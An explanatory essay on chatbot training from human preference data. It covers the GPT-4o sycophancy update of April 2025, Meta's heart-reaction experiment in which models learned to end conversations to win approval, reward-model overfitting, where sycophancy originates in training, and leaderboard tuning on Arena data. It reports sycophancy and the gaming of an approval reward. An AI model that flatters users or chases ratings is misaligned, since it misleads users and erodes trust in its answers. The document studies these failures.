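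A personalized chatbot could also reinforce harmful preferences. Someone who likes to hear that they're right might get more and more agreement, and someone drawn to a conspiracy theory might get more of it. Gârbacea proposes keeping accuracy and safety outside personalization and exposing users to a range of views. This seems right for clear cases, but people also disagree about which topics are sensitive and what counts as harm. Personalization leaves developers with fewer disagreements to settle for everyone, but they still need a way to settle the ones that remain.

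Finally, the apparent minority may be only noise. An 80/20 split can mean that a fifth of people always prefer long answers, or that everyone picks the long answer a fifth of the time because they're distracted or the two answers are about equally good. Personalization would help in the first case but would fit the model to random choices in the second. Gârbacea replies that some preferences are stable and that unstable ones require better models, but a developer still can't tell from this which case applies to a given dataset.

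Repeated questions can distinguish a stable minority preference from noise. Suppose researchers give the people who chose the long answer a similar comparison a few weeks later. If they belong to a stable minority, nearly all of them will choose the long answer again. If the first choice was noise, only about 20% will. A few hundred repeated comparisons could separate the two cases, but a dataset that records one anonymous label per pair can't, whatever its size.

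## Deployed chatbots and public leaderboards

Deployed chatbots collect far more feedback than any of these experiments did. Much of it is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, which carries less information than a preference pair. Companies also change many things between versions, so when a chatbot's behavior shifts, it is often hard to tell whether the feedback caused it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

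The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

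The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of behavior. In A/B tests, which compare the new version with the old one on real users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

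According to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting, the version won its A/B tests because users came back more often, but the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had called it too sycophantic before the launch. OpenAI, however, says its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the newspaper's reporting is right, the company noticed the fault and launched the version anyway.

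The rollback is good evidence that the update as a whole caused the change, since the earlier version was more balanced, but it doesn't show which part of the update was responsible. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, the company said without qualification that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, it gave only an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem together. It believed these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

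All of this is plausible, but neither account reports training the same update without the thumbs ratings and comparing the two, which would settle the question.

### When users like the fault

The flattery, unlike a rare harm, was common enough for the public to notice within days, but the A/B test counted it as an improvement. If flattery raised the share of thumbs-up among rated answers from 60% to 65%, the gain would be a little over two standard errors with 1,000 ratings per version and about 23 with 100,000. A larger test would therefore only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

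A direct measure of sycophancy could have revealed the problem, and OpenAI said it was adding one to its launch process. It also said it would treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

The GPT-4o sycophancy episode looks like a broad tendency getting stronger. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time before the update, and agreeing with the user is a simple habit that applies to almost any conversation. But OpenAI added a new kind of feedback to the training and didn't say how the model's behavior varied with the number of ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell what the model learned from the last million ratings.

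### A controlled test with heart reactions

Meta has published a randomized comparison, which the GPT-4o case lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a Meta AI user would react to an answer with a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, varying only the weight on this prediction and keeping the weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) fixed. They randomly assigned users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

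| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions, compared with the first version | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score, compared with the first version | | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The tuned models became more cheerful in tone and used more exclamation marks. Users often end a conversation by giving a heart, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The models therefore learned to end conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the third version said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

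The reward model's average score closely tracked the rate of hearts in live tests, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten earlier chatbot versions. But the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized correct refusals. Predicting hearts more accurately wouldn't fix either problem, because hearts are the wrong measure of whether an answer is true or a refusal is correct.

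Because only one weight changed, this experiment shows that training on users' approval caused the change in the model's tone and made it less helpful by Meta's own measure. That makes OpenAI's suspicion about the thumbs ratings more credible but doesn't confirm it, since the Meta team didn't measure sycophancy. They also varied the weight on the feedback rather than the amount, so the results don't show what the model would have learned from more hearts.

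#### A failure that users did reveal

A later Meta project caught a bad update because users' behavior contradicted the reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Eight went through week-long randomized tests after the public launch. On prompts from users, the reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. The figure was only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing, and the amount of use fell by 2.9% among people who used the characters at all.

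The team concluded that version 12 had overfitted the reward model. It now aims for a win rate of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. The same check would probably have missed the fault in GPT-4o, since the offline evaluations and the users' responses both supported launching it.

The gains from successive versions didn't shrink steadily. Version 14 raised the share of people using the characters by 8.8%, the largest gain of any version. Each round used fresh conversations with recent models, which fits the earlier evidence that stale pairs cause much of the plateau in average scores. However, the team also changed the training algorithm and added image generation, so the preference data can't account for all of the gains.

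### Sycophancy before preference training

If preference data strengthened a tendency in GPT-4o, that tendency must have had an earlier source. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the source in three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They used three tests to compare the models before and after preference training. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic answers.

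| Test | SmolLM3, 3 billion parameters | OLMo 3, 7 billion | Tülu 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validates the user or avoids direct advice on personal matters | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Across all nine, the score rose by an average of 0.3 points. Most of the sycophancy was already present before preference training, once the models had learned from text and example answers.

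The first row needs some caution. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that this kind of test mixes how far a user's claim moves the model with how confident the model was in its initial answer. Later training changes that initial confidence far more, so a model could give way less often just because it had become surer of its answers.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of how preference training can strengthen sycophancy without creating it. In its analysis, sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the model's high-reward answers. For example, if 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic but 50% of its highest-scoring answers are, training toward high scores makes sycophancy more common. If the reward favors honest disagreement instead, the same training could make sycophancy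 rarer, which would fit the mixture of rises and falls in the table.

The title *Don't Blame The Preferences* is too strong if it is meant to cover cases like GPT-4o. Most of the preference pairs for Olmo 3 compared a large model's answer with a small model's, so they contained little information about what users approve of. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could easily push a model harder toward agreement. Still, collecting more feedback doesn't inevitably make chatbots sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured flattery and agreement in a range of chatbots and found no substantial rise over time.

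### Training on Arena data

Chatbot Arena's public leaderboard gives developers a reason to train on Arena's own preference data. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique by a team with access to models and Arena data from the company Cohere, reports an experiment on how much this helps.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, each time on the same number of examples, about 166,000. Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples, and the rest was a general mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. The paper tested each model on Arena-Hard and MMLU. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and GPT-4o chose between each model's answers and those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

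| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but with diminishing returns. The first 50,000 or so Arena examples added 3.8 points per 10,000, and the next 67,000 added 1.1 points per 10,000. Part of that slowdown may come from losing other data, since the total was fixed and each added Arena example replaced some of it.

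The team trained on example answers rather than preference pairs, so the experiment shows the value of matching the test's prompts and style more than the value of people's votes. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with repeated prompts. In the Arena traffic that reached Cohere's models, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

The paper interprets the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains are highly specific to Arena, but the scores are only weak evidence for this. MMLU mostly tests facts that a model learned much earlier, so a model could become better at every kind of conversation without scoring higher. Tests of conversations from other sources would have been a better comparison. Neither test measures safety, and the relabeling experiment by Movva and colleagues showed that Arena votes can teach a reward model to prefer unsafe answers.

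More data from Arena also can't cover topics that its users don't raise. A released sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

Arena replied that the headline gain of 112% (from 23.5% to 49.9%) was unrelated to its live leaderboard, because Arena-Hard is a fixed set of prompts judged by a language model, with no human votes. The objection is fair. *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that rankings on Arena-Hard have a 98.6% correlation with those on the leaderboard, but this was measured across existing models and needn't hold for a model trained on similar prompts. The paper's 2025 NeurIPS version keeps the 112% figure and describes it as a gain on Arena-Hard.

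Developers can also fit a model to the voters by testing many variants and publishing the best. The team counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard in the months before it released Llama 4. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 version on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They added the publicly available version separately. The statement confirms that Meta tuned a model for preferences, but not which data it used or how much the tuning raised the score.

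### What developers still collect, and why

Lambert writes that professional workers still produce the preference data for the most popular models, though the balance between human and AI labels in the latest ones isn't public. A smaller contract for this data might cost about $500,000 and deliver weekly batches for six weeks. The buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

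Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that they never used in a final model. The reasons he gives are separate from diminishing returns. Early batches often have quality problems, data that doesn't fit a team's training system goes stale, and few organizations have the expertise to use it well. Many new teams skip human labels and rely on AI feedback or existing reward models, mainly because collecting comparisons is expensive and complicated. Besides comparisons, companies now pay people mostly to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do.

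Nie and colleagues at Meta used comparisons by trained annotators as the main reward signal for the company's AI characters. They had far more data from users, including emoji reactions and whether people continued the conversation, but found it too noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only two of those user signals, and only to select example answers for training. They also kept a small set of preference pairs for DPO, to quickly fix urgent problems with safety and style.

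OpenAI's May 2025 account says the company combines rewards for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that users like, and that follow the Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It said it was concerned that short-term approval had pushed training in the wrong direction, not that further ratings had stopped changing the model.

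Checkable rewards have spread where a program can verify the answer, as in mathematics and code. Nie and colleagues note that friendly conversation has no such check, which helps explain why preferences remain important there. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 train on preferences first and then on checkable rewards. The Olmo team came closest to giving diminishing returns as a reason for changing its data, when it switched to preference pairs with a clearer contrast.

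Checkable rewards don't remove the faults people associate with preference data. A program that verifies a sum, for example, can't penalize flattery. In tests by Yang and colleagues, OLMo 3 agreed with users' stated opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after the stage with checkable rewards.
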